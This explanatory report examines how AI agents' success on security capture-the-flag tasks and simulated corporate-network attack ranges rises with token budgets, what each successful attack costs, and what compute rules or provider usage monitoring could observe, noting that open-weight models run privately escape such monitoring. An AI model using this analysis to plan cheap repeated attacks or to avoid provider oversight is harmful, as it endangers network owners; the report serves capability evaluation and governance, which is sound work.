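# How AI hacking ability grows with inference compute, and what that means for control

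## How can an AI's hacking ability depend on the computing power it uses?

Hacking here means using a flaw in a computer system to make it do something its owner did not permit. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now do much of this work themselves. How much a given model can do depends partly on how much computing power it may use while it works, much as a human expert's results depend on the hours available.

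A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Official definitions vary, and the *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen, including one as broad as "the inability to withstand adversity". An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability, or, in the words of NICCS's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, a "technique to breach the security" of a system. Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate tasks, and a tool can be good at the first and useless at the second. Fuzzing, for instance, only looks for flaws, by automatically testing a program with very many generated inputs, often malformed, to see which make it fail. It is also the older way of using computing power to find bugs. Researchers have measured how much computing power it takes to find each additional bug this way, so fuzzing is a natural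 comparison for AI.

### Training, inference and tokens

A model uses computing power ("compute") at two stages. Developers use training compute to make the model, first teaching it to predict text and then refining it with feedback. Running the finished model on a task uses inference compute. The developer pays for training once, but somebody pays for inference every time the model is used, which makes inference compute much easier to concentrate on particular tasks. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a user can use 1,000 times more inference compute on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy one, whereas a bigger training run makes every later use more expensive.

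Within limits, training compute and inference compute can substitute for each other. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs, on average, roughly 25 times as much inference compute (about 1.4 powers of ten) to perform equally well. Larger models get more out of each token on long, hard tasks, and the gains from inference eventually level off, so extra inference alone does not turn a weak model into a strong one.

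Inference compute is usually measured in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is typically a short word or part of a longer one. A brief chatbot answer takes a few hundred tokens. An agent, which is a model that works in a loop, takes far more. It runs a tool, such as a command line, reads the result, chooses the next step, and repeats this until it finishes or is stopped. Each step uses tokens for the new text and also for the history of the run, which the model normally rereads every time. An agent with 100,000 tokens of history uses 10 million tokens in about 100 further steps, so a budget of millions of tokens is smaller than it sounds.

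A token budget is the largest number of tokens an agent may use on one attempt. Testers count different things towards it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts everything: input, output, and the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) weights tokens because they differ in cost, so an output token counts twice as much as a fresh input token, and input already processed and stored counts only a tenth as much. A budget of five million tokens is therefore not equivalent under the two rules. A token also takes more computation in a larger model. Some testers instead limit steps, time or spending, which AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* lists alongside token limits.

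Long runs can also exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. A run of many millions of tokens is many times longer than any window in the AISI study. Context compaction lets the run continue by having the model replace its earlier steps with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered it whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models. A summary can leave out something the agent needs later, so poor compaction alone can lower a score.

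### How testers measure hacking ability

A narrow cyber task is a self-contained security puzzle. Security professionals call it a capture-the-flag (CTF) task because the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of information, the flag, which a program can check automatically. McFadyen and colleagues use 71 of these tasks.

A cyber range is a more demanding test. It is a simulated network in which an agent must link many steps to reach a goal, so one unsolved step can block everything after it. AISI has built one range that imitates a 32-step attack on a corporate network and another that imitates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The corporate range is called The Last Ones, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

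To put tasks of such different sizes on one scale, testers use the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure with a success rate of 50%. At that rate, a horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, however long the model itself takes. The evaluation nonprofit METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not mean the model can work alone for two hours. AISI reports horizons for security tasks at a stricter 80% success rate, and states a limit of 2.5 million tokens next to the estimate. Readers need to know the limit because changing it changes the horizon.

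### One long attempt or several independent ones

An operator with a budget of 50 million tokens can use them serially or in parallel. Serial use puts all of them into one long run, which gives the agent room to explore, notice a mistake and fix it. In parallel use, the operator might start ten separate runs of 5 million tokens each and hope that one of them works.

The arithmetic of parallel spending is short. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the others, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

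1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 5% and k = 20, the chance that all twenty attempts fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. Another twenty attempts raise that chance only to 87%, and each later batch adds less. Even so, a model that fails 95% of the time is more likely than not to succeed for someone who can pay for twenty attempts and needs only one to work.

Real attempts are not fully independent, and the formula tends to overestimate success across a whole set of tasks. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that it gives an upper bound when outcomes are correlated. Most of the shortfall comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, twenty attempts at each should solve about 64 of them. If it instead has a 50% chance on ten of the tasks and no chance on the other ninety, its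 average is still 5%, but twenty attempts at each task would solve only about ten, and so would a thousand.

Bay and Yearick analysed published logs and found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem once they had separated out this spread of difficulty. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) similarly warns that pooling security tasks of mixed difficulty can make independent attempts look correlated, and that attempts may be independent even if they share a model or a prompt. The formula is therefore reasonable for a single task with a known p, but risky for a benchmark average. On live systems, unlike in puzzles, a failed attempt may also alert the owner and make the next one less likely to succeed.

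The gains from repeated attempts are still fairly regular. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated attempts, fitted a simple curve to the share of problems that a model solves at least once. In this curve, the logarithm of the share follows a power law in the number of attempts. The fit was looser than for the comparable training laws, and worst on one set of mathematics problems, but it was good enough to suggest that testers can forecast the gains.

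Whether one long run or several short ones work better depends on how much work a task needs before any attempt can succeed. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run on a full budget with ten runs on a tenth of it each. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools, the share solved rose from 42% with one long run to 61% with ten short ones. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line, it rose only from 66% to 72%, and splitting the budget didn't help until the total reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens. Newer models also gained less from splitting than older ones. The comparison left out security tasks. Run length probably matters for them too, but this is a guess based on their being more like TerminalBench than an exam.

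Running more attempts in parallel also requires a way to tell which one worked. For many questions this is the main limit, and Bay and Yearick show that taking a vote among a model's answers can make it settle more firmly on a wrong one. Hacking mostly avoids this problem because a flag is either right or wrong, and an exploit either works or doesn't.

### What a failed test means

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. One attempt succeeds after 1 million tokens, one after 4 million and one after 20 million, and two never succeed. A tester who stops every attempt at 2.5 million tokens would correctly report a success rate of 20%, while one who allows 50 million would correctly report 60% for the same model and task.

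A score without its budget is therefore ambiguous, because a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester stopped the run too early. McFadyen and colleagues compare testing a model on a tight budget to testing a human expert "under severe time pressure". *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model for security work, applies the point to Cybench, a widely used set of CTF tasks, arguing that a score without a stated budget reflects the budget as much as the model.

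The error is also systematic. AISI finds that agents use more tokens on tasks that take people longer, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. These tasks are the most relevant to real attacks. One example is The Last Ones, which no model that AISI tested completed on a budget below 30 million tokens.

Testers can't assume that every run that hit its token limit needed more tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which describes a joint testing exercise, reports that one model had used all of its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench. Doubling the limit barely changed the result, and the testers suspected that the model was using its tokens unproductively. Doubling is a small increase, though, and a task that needs 20 million tokens would fail at both limits. Other runs fail before reaching their limit. On TerminalBench,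 when McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was right, about 61% of the failed runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer.

A curve of success rate against token budget is more informative than any single score. Testers can plot it from one set of runs by letting each run continue to a high limit, recording the token count at which it first succeeds, and counting how many runs would have succeeded under any smaller limit. This method may slightly underestimate success at small budgets if agents can see how much they have left, as they can in *Agent in a Bottle*, because an agent might pace itself differently with less. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, as most of AISI's curves for security tasks are, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A flat curve is harder to interpret because the model may have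 reached the limit of its ability, or a cap on steps or a poor summary may be holding it back.

### What control would need to observe

If more computing power makes the same model a more capable attacker, anyone who wants to limit attacks can try to control the computing power or what people do with the model. Compute-based governance uses rules on chips, data centres, cloud services or the amount of computation. With usage monitoring, a provider observes accounts and requests to detect and stop misuse.

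Existing rules on compute mostly concern training. The European Union's AI Act, as Ord describes, places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). To apply a rule like this, a regulator needs to know who trained a model and how much computation the training took. The regulator can't tell from this how many tokens somebody later uses to attack a particular network. To regulate inference, it would need to know who owns or rents the chips, how heavily they use them and, hardest of all, for what purpose, since a company testing its own software and a criminal attacking it may run the same model on the same hardware for the same number of hours.

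The location of the chips also matters. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that an agent running its own copy of a model needs substantial hardware on site, while an agent that calls a provider's service can operate from an ordinary laptop with an internet connection. In the second case, the operator owns nothing that would appear in a chip registry, and the computation happens in the provider's data centre alongside other customers' requests.

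The provider, however, can see those requests. Usage monitoring depends on this, but it is still difficult. A provider has to recognise what an agent is doing, distinguish authorised testing from an attack, and connect related attempts, because twenty independent tries may not look like one campaign. With a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service or an approved host, the records needed for this at least exist. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. When an operator runs one on private hardware, the developer has no account or requests to examine, and only the hardware can be observed.

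## How much does success at security tasks rise with a larger budget?

Most of the direct evidence comes from AISI. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, published results from two private sets of security tasks. Each ran some of its tasks on models from before November 2025 and on models from that month, with far higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular, which limits turns (passes through the agent's loop) instead of tokens, allowed 1,000. Private tasks are better for this purpose than public ones because their solutions are less likely to be in a model's training data.

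Larger budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, but more for the newer ones. In AISI's data the rise was roughly log-linear, meaning each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. The newer models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. Earlier models had mostly wasted extra budget because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a failure.

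AISI illustrates the effect with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller, or about 4.6 doublings, so the gain of 25 points comes to about 5.4 points per doubling:

success ≈ 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(budget / 2 million)

The success rate is six times higher with 25 times the tokens. On the same line, a 50% success rate would take about 650 million tokens. The line reaches zero at about 1 million tokens. Since a success rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, the line can only describe the middle of a curve that bends at both ends.

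Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. This is the study's most striking result, but it rests on few tasks. AISI doesn't give the size of its subset, but its suite had 71 tasks in the later paper by McFadyen and colleagues, so 8% is probably six tasks or fewer. Luck may also account for some of them. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task within 10 million tokens, there is about a one-in-three chance that ten attempts will all fail, and the task will then seem to need more tokens. AISI considers its samples large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

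### Why each doubling adds about the same amount

The success rate rises by a steady amount with each doubling of the token budget if tasks differ widely in how many tokens they need. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, five need between 1 and 2 million tokens, five between 2 and 4 million, five between 4 and 8 million, and so on. Each doubling of the budget then adds five percentage points to the success rate. AISI gave much the same explanation in a July 2026 follow-up across several fields, saying that each larger budget brings more tasks within reach.

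If this is right, the slope depends on which tasks the testers choose as well as on the model. If many tasks in a suite need around 20 million tokens, success would jump near that budget, while on a suite of easy puzzles it would level off early. The 5.4-point figure therefore can't be applied to a different set of tasks, let alone to real targets.

### Larger gains for newer models

McFadyen and colleagues, whose paper supplies much of the detail behind AISI's follow-up, compared more models. For security, they reused data that AISI had collected under conditions close to those of their main experiment. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, each attempted the 71 narrow tasks five times with up to 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving at the limit, but the paper's test for this is lenient. It counts a curve as still rising if its slope over the last doubling of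 tokens is at least one percentage point per tenfold increase. With 355 attempts per model, two successes after 25 million tokens are enough to pass.

The evidence for differences between generations is stronger. Newer models tended to have steeper curves, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and steepness (1 would mean that the two rankings match perfectly). McFadyen and colleagues also estimated how performance on a security task of average difficulty changed between the oldest and the newest release date. The chance that a model solved the task at least twice in five attempts rose by about 49 percentage points. On tasks that a model could solve at all, its success rate rose by about 22 percentage points, and the output tokens it needed fell by about three quarters. Any fixed token limit therefore becomes less of an obstacle as models improve.

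Although newer models do better on average, AISI finds that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Steeper curves also don't appear in every dataset. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that the largest useful budget grew over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend.

### What the budget does to time horizons

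With a larger budget, models can also reliably finish longer tasks. In the July study, AISI put the 80% horizon of the best models at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours over the same range. Both horizons grew six- or sevenfold with a budget twenty times larger, so each doubling of the budget lengthened them by 50% to 60%.

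For comparison, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. Raising the token limit twentyfold on an existing model therefore increases the horizon about as much as a year of newer models would at the old limit.

The token limit also affects how fast progress appears. For models released in the year before the July study, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. Both ranges are well below the earlier trend's 4.7 months, mainly because the later fit covers only recent models,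 which had improved faster.

The figure of 14 hours is much less certain than the direction of the change. In May the longest task in AISI's suite took a person 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, 14 hours is an extrapolation. Only six tasks took eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt without the limit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the limit. AISI wrote in May that success rates without the limit were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate". The July estimates use a penalised fit, a statistical method that limits extreme estimates when there is too little data to determine a value. A different method, or a few harder tasks, could change the estimate by hours.

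The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 software tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Both of AISI's increases start above 30 minutes, so if security tasks behave like software tasks, they fall where difficulty rises steadily.

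### How many tokens a task needs

AISI also measured how the tokens needed for a task depend on the time it takes a person. For each of 78 security tasks of its own and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any model. The results follow a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b

The fitted exponent b is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 times as many tokens if b is 0.7, and twice as many if b is 1.0.

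AISI says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions, and The Decoder repeats this summary. These figures don't fit the power law's exponent. The table compares them with the power law's predictions, starting from one million tokens for an hour-long task.

| Human time | Tokens if b = 0.7 | Tokens if b = 1.0 | AISI's rounded example |
|---|---|---|---|
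| 1 minute | 57,000 | 17,000 | thousands |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 1 million | millions |
| 40-hour week | 13 million | 40 million | billions |

An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so with an exponent of at most 1.0, tokens can grow at most 60-fold between the first two rows. Growth from thousands to millions of tokens is about a thousandfold, which requires an exponent of about 1.7. Even a generous reading, with 9,000 tokens for the minute and 1 million for the hour, requires an exponent of 1.15.

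AISI described the analysis behind the fit as forthcoming, and its article doesn't resolve the conflict. The Last Ones offers a rough check, since it would take an expert about 20 hours and no model completed it on less than 30 million tokens. If a one-hour task takes one million tokens, an exponent of 1.0 predicts 20 million for The Last Ones, while a line through AISI's examples for an hour and a working week predicts more than 250 million. The first prediction is much closer to 30 million, so the exponent is the safer guide. The mention of billions may come partly from MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One model used up to a billion tokens there on work that would take an engineer weeks.

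The fit includes only tasks that some model solved, and no run could exceed its token limit, so long tasks that need very large budgets are missing. This probably makes the exponent look lower than it is. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) has a similar problem, because it fitted its exponent of 0.644 for GPT-5.4 only to mathematics and programming puzzles that the model solved at least half the time.

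The time a human needs for a single task only weakly predicts how many tokens an AI agent will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use with experts' estimates of difficulty on 500 software tasks and found only a modest association. On about 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour, agents used fewer tokens than on the average task rated at under 15 minutes. AISI's tasks cover a much wider range of lengths, which can make an average trend clear even if individual tasks fall far from it.

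An exponent near 1.0 still helps to interpret large budgets. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models use more compute. They may be completing larger tasks, or they may be using more compute relative to the cost of having a person do the same task. At an exponent of 1.0, tokens per hour of human work stay constant as tasks get longer, so a successful run of 50 million tokens mostly reflects a long task.

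If a lack of tokens were all that stopped models, the power law implies that twenty times the budget would let them complete tasks at least twenty times longer. The frontier horizon grew only sevenfold. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since the power law uses the fewest tokens any model needed to succeed and the horizon requires 80% reliability, but the gap suggests that models fail many long tasks for reasons that more tokens don't fix.

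### A complete attack on a simulated network

The Last Ones has 32 steps across four subnetworks and about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network but no login details, and it has to reach a protected database. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

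The curves for this range plot steps completed against tokens used. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten early, while those for the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps at 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 showed no plateau either and completed the range in 2 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

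More tokens didn't always help. McFadyen and colleagues looked at five runs of the newer Mythos Preview and judged that its progress had levelled off by the end, at a high average that was still short of full completion. They would have counted one more step in any one of the five runs as continued growth, so none of the runs can have advanced between 50 and 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models they compared on the range, also levelled off, but much earlier in the attack. The other three models were still progressing.

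Ten runs can show that a model can complete the range, but they are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65%, and with 6 in 10 it is about 26% to 88%. Based on these results alone, the newer version of Mythos Preview might be no better at this range than the older one, and Mythos Preview might be no better than GPT-5.5.

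The range is also easier to attack than a defended network because it has no active defenders, lacks some common security tools, and doesn't penalise an agent for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, even though such tests cost more and depend on the defenders' skill. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges.

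Defenders could change the shape of the curve as well as its height. Another 50 million tokens give the model more chances to find the next step, but on a defended network they also mean more actions that somebody may notice. Success could then stop rising, or even fall, at a budget where it would still be rising on an undefended range. The published curves don't show whether this happens, because none of them includes a defender.

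### Why checkable feedback may make budgets productive

More tokens help only if the agent can tell which of its ideas are working, as it often can when it is looking for a flag or testing an exploit. An agent that knows an attempt has failed can try something else. If it can't tell, it may stop at a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

The differences between fields fit this explanation. AISI reports the strongest gains in fields where agents can check their work, such as code, security and mathematics. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

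McFadyen and colleagues tested feedback more directly. They ran five benchmarks outside security under two conditions. In one, they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other, they told it only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing further answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, it added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. The other three benchmarks showed no significant difference between the conditions. For TerminalBench, at least, this may be because agents can run their own checks at the command line and so need less feedback.

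AISI made no such comparison on the security tasks. It always told the models whether they had succeeded, so its data don't show how much of the gain on these tasks depends on feedback. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from other fields. A real attack would probably provide clear feedback at some steps and little at others. For example, an agent can usually tell whether it has gained access to a machine, but not whether it has overlooked an easier route.

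### Whether software tasks show the same pattern

Software tasks also provide checkable feedback, but they benefit less from large budgets than security tasks do, so checkable feedback alone does not seem to explain the gains on security tasks. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Gains are small beyond the highest budgets that testers commonly use. McFadyen and colleagues found an extra 1.3 points on TerminalBench between 7.3 and 10 million tokens, and an extra 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro between 16 and 30 million.

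METR's results are similar. In November 2025, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found the benefit "modest beyond 5M tokens". METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. Both models date from November 2025, like the newer models in AISI and Irregular's study, so weaker models don't explain METR's flat curves. The tasks or the software around the model more likely explain the difference.

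The divide between software and security isn't simple, however, because models also made progress on MirrorCode, a software benchmark, with up to a billion tokens. On RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks, results kept improving as researchers took the best of more attempts, though a single long run typically levelled off. In the METR staff post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, joelbkr suggests that the tasks that benefit most are large projects that divide into parts and experiments that reward trying many options that each take little compute. The post also says that the limits are "currently unclear" to METR.

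According to METR (2026), a score at one fixed budget is enough for most purposes if performance levels off early. Most of the software results above roughly level off at around 10 million tokens, but AISI's security results do not.

### The agent software as a possible cause

Part of what looks like a model's ability to use 50 million tokens may come from the software that runs the agent's loop, gives it tools and compacts its history. AISI and Irregular both used some form of compaction, and AISI says it can't separate the software's contribution from the model's.

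METR's comparisons suggest that the effect of agent software varies. METR found no significant difference between its own software and Claude Code with Opus 4.5, or Codex with GPT-5. The difference was much larger with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where METR measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes with its own software and estimated less than an hour with Codex, though the two sets of tasks weren't identical. A simple agent with automatic compaction also appeared to do worse than METR's standard one.

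This problem affects the absolute success rates more than the comparison between older and newer models, because AISI ran both sets of models with the same type of software and the newer ones still gained more. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their agent simple and treat their results as a lower bound, so an operator who puts more work into the software could reach the same success rate with fewer tokens.

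## What does one successful attack in a test cost?

AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's runs of 1,000 turns averaged under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. These figures are per attempt, so the total cost of a success also includes any failed attempts.

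Cost per success includes those failures. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines it as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If p is the success rate, this is the same as:

cost per success = average cost of a successful attempt + average cost of a failed attempt × (1 − p) / p

The fraction (1 − p) / p is the number of failures for each success. It is 1 at a success rate of 50% and 99 at a success rate of 1%.

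Irregular reports results for a leading model on two of its own challenges. On the first, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, so each success cost $224, including the failed runs. On the second, which was longer, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, so each success cost $965. A successful run on the longer challenge cost only $7.15 by itself, so failed runs accounted for more than 99% of the $965. Successful runs are cheap because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failed run often continues to its limit.

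Even at a success rate of 1.7%, one successful attack costs only $224. Irregular therefore argues that testers should treat such a challenge as practically solved.

Failures add less to the cost of a successful attack when success is common. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) measured how often AI agents could reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Successful runs cost about $2.50 on average, and all cases, including failures, averaged $4.00 to $4.70.

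Cost per success is an average, and the actual bill can be much higher or lower. At a success rate of 1.7%, half of all operators would succeed within 41 runs, or about $156, but one in twenty would need more than 175 runs, or about $670. The success rate is also uncertain. Irregular doesn't say how many runs it made, but one success in 24 runs would give its 4.16% figure. If that is the source, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

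When a model never solves a task, its cost per success can't be measured, but the money spent still gives a rough minimum. If all of n independent attempts fail, the true success rate is unlikely to be above 3/n (at 95% confidence), so the cost per success is probably more than a third of the total spent. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that the tester abandoned after $2. The first probably costs more than $3,300 per success, while the second might cost less than a dollar.

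### Why the cost falls and then rises

The cost per success depends on the budget at which the tester stops each attempt. AISI expects it to be very high at small budgets, because almost every attempt ends before it can succeed. It falls as the budget grows and more attempts reach the goal. Eventually it rises again, because most of the attempts still running have made a fatal error, followed a dead end or met a problem that the model can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on subsets of their difficult challenges.

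The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A model makes 100 attempts at one task, and a million tokens cost $1. One attempt succeeds after 2 million tokens, nine after 4 million, fifteen after 8 million, eight after 15 million and three after 40 million. The other 64 never succeed.

| Token limit per attempt (invented) | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | $100 | no success |
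| 2 million | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| 5 million | 10 | $488 | $49 |
| 10 million | 25 | $908 | $36 |
| 20 million | 33 | $1,618 | $49 |
| 50 million | 36 | $3,598 | $100 |

The average cost per success falls as long as each additional success costs less than the current average. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 million tokens adds fifteen successes for $420, or $28 each, which brings the average down from $49. Raising it from 10 to 20 million adds eight for $710, or $89 each, which pushes the average up. The success rate keeps rising up to 50 million tokens, so getting the most successes means paying more than the minimum cost per success.

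The number of tokens needed per success also rises with the token limit on a log-linear curve. In AISI's illustration, the success rate rises from 5% at a limit of 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. A success takes about 40 million tokens across all runs at the smaller limit and about 130 million at the larger one, even allowing for runs that succeed early and stop.

This calculation averages over many tasks, and short attempts are not better value on all of them. On The Last Ones, no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens, so attempts with lower limits would have been wasted, however many were run.

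Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured the rising part of the curve on Cybench. The model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the challenges with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. They put the cost per solved challenge at $1.03 with the lower limit and $1.45 with the higher one. They seem to have divided the total cost of three rounds of attempts by the average number of challenges solved in one round, so the cost per successful attempt was probably a third as much, about $0.34 and $0.48. By either calculation, the higher limit raised the cost per success by about 40%. Using the lower estimates, each additional success cost about $1.50.

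*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark built on real-world software, also found diminishing returns from longer and more expensive runs. Extending the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes raised success rates substantially, but a further 30 minutes helped less. The best model depended on the budget. Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly under tight spending limits because its tokens were expensive, but could achieve the best results with a large enough budget.

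### Repeated attempts against longer ones

In AISI's illustration, one attempt of 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time. If the same tokens were split into twenty-five attempts of 2 million, each with an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. The real gain from repeated attempts is smaller because tasks differ in difficulty, and only measurements can show how much smaller.

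Early evidence showed only small gains from repeated attempts. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave small models one to five attempts at each task in several CTF collections. On NYU CTF Bench, a set of university-level tasks, its 14-billion-parameter model solved 7.7% with one attempt and 9.6% with two. If all tasks had been equally hard, two attempts would have solved about 15%. The first round took about 13 attempts per task solved, and the second took about 49 per additional task. The gains shrank further towards five attempts.

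Results from 2026 show the same basic pattern, with stronger models and larger gains. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran an ordinary coding agent twice on 104 web security tasks with each of three OpenAI models. The last two columns of the table are calculations from their results. The final column assumes that an operator repeats only the tasks that failed the first time and these repeats cost as much as the average successful or failed attempt.

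| Model | Cost limit per attempt | Solved per round (average) | Solved in either round | Cost per success in one round | Estimated cost of each success added by a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.75 | 70 | 81 | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.50 | 83 | 92 | $0.61 | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | 96 | 99 | $0.72 | $6.20 |

Repeating the attempts was worthwhile for anyone who needed those tasks solved, but each added success cost three to nine times the average. The estimate for GPT-5.5 rests on only three tasks. GPT-5.5's failed attempts cost $3.47, compared with $0.44 for its successes, partly because its cost limit was higher.

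Repeating an attempt still helps because the outcome varies a good deal. GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each round, but only 59 in both. It solved another 22 in just one of the rounds, so a single attempt at those tasks would not have reliably shown whether the model could do them.

A more systematic search within one attempt can partly replace a second attempt. PentestGPT V2, a specialised system that searches through possible attack steps, solved 85.0% of the same tasks with GPT-5.2, while the ordinary agent averaged 79.8% in one round and reached 88.5% over two. PentestGPT V2 may also be cheaper. Its median cost was $0.18 per task, and the ordinary agent's mean cost was $0.49 per attempt, but a median and a mean aren't directly comparable. Dhakal and colleagues also took PentestGPT V2's results from its own paper and did not rerun it.

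These studies don't show whether longer or repeated attempts are cheaper, because none of them tested one model on the same security tasks with the same total budget for each method. They do show that both methods become expensive for much the same reason. The model solves the easier tasks early, and further spending goes mostly to tasks it has little or no chance of solving.

### The Zero Energy test

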